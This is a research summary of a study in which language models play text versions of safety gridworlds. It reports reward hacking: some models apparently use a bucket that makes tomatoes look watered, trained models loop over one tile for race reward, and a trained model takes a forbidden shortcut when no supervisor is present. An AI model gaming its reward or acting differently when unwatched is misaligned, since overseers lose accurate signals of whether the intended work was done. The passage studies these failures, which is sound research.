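### Exploits in text gridworlds

In 2017, Leike and colleagues published a set of small grid worlds for testing safety problems. Each world gives the agent a reward and keeps a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these worlds into text and had language models play them.

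One of them contains something close to a delusion box. The agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Çağatan and Zhao ran four models on it without any training on the task:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

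Three of the models saw more reward than they had earned, which is consistent with some use of the bucket. This is weak evidence of wireheading, because the prompts showed the models the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the reward, so a model might have gone to the bucket without knowing what it did. In another world, a model walked into a tile that shut it down because it mistook the tile for an object to collect, and it scored high on safety as a result. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on the tomato world, so the result does not show whether training teaches an agent to tamper.

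They did train smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the other worlds. In the boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and gets a reward for entering certain tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on the loop before they had tried a full lap. But the loop gives almost as much reward as the race, so even an ideal reward learner would gain little from racing. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without any training, had a hidden score of 48 but an observed reward of only 24. The reward was badly specified, like the one that made Ring and Orseau's robot turn in circles, and the models did not tamper with the reward signal.

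A world with an absent supervisor is closer to the theory. The agent can take a shortcut, which reduces its reward only if a supervisor is present. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40, close to the estimated maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. The untrained versions of these models showed no such gap. Training therefore moved the model towards behaviour that brought high reward and away from what the designers wanted, as expected of a reward learner, but again without any tampering.

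Attempts to make the models explore more did not help. A prompt that told them to question the obvious move only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for random choices had no effect, and a bonus ten times larger made their output incoherent. Metoyer's agents failed by remaining almost random instead, so adding randomness is unlikely to be a general solution.
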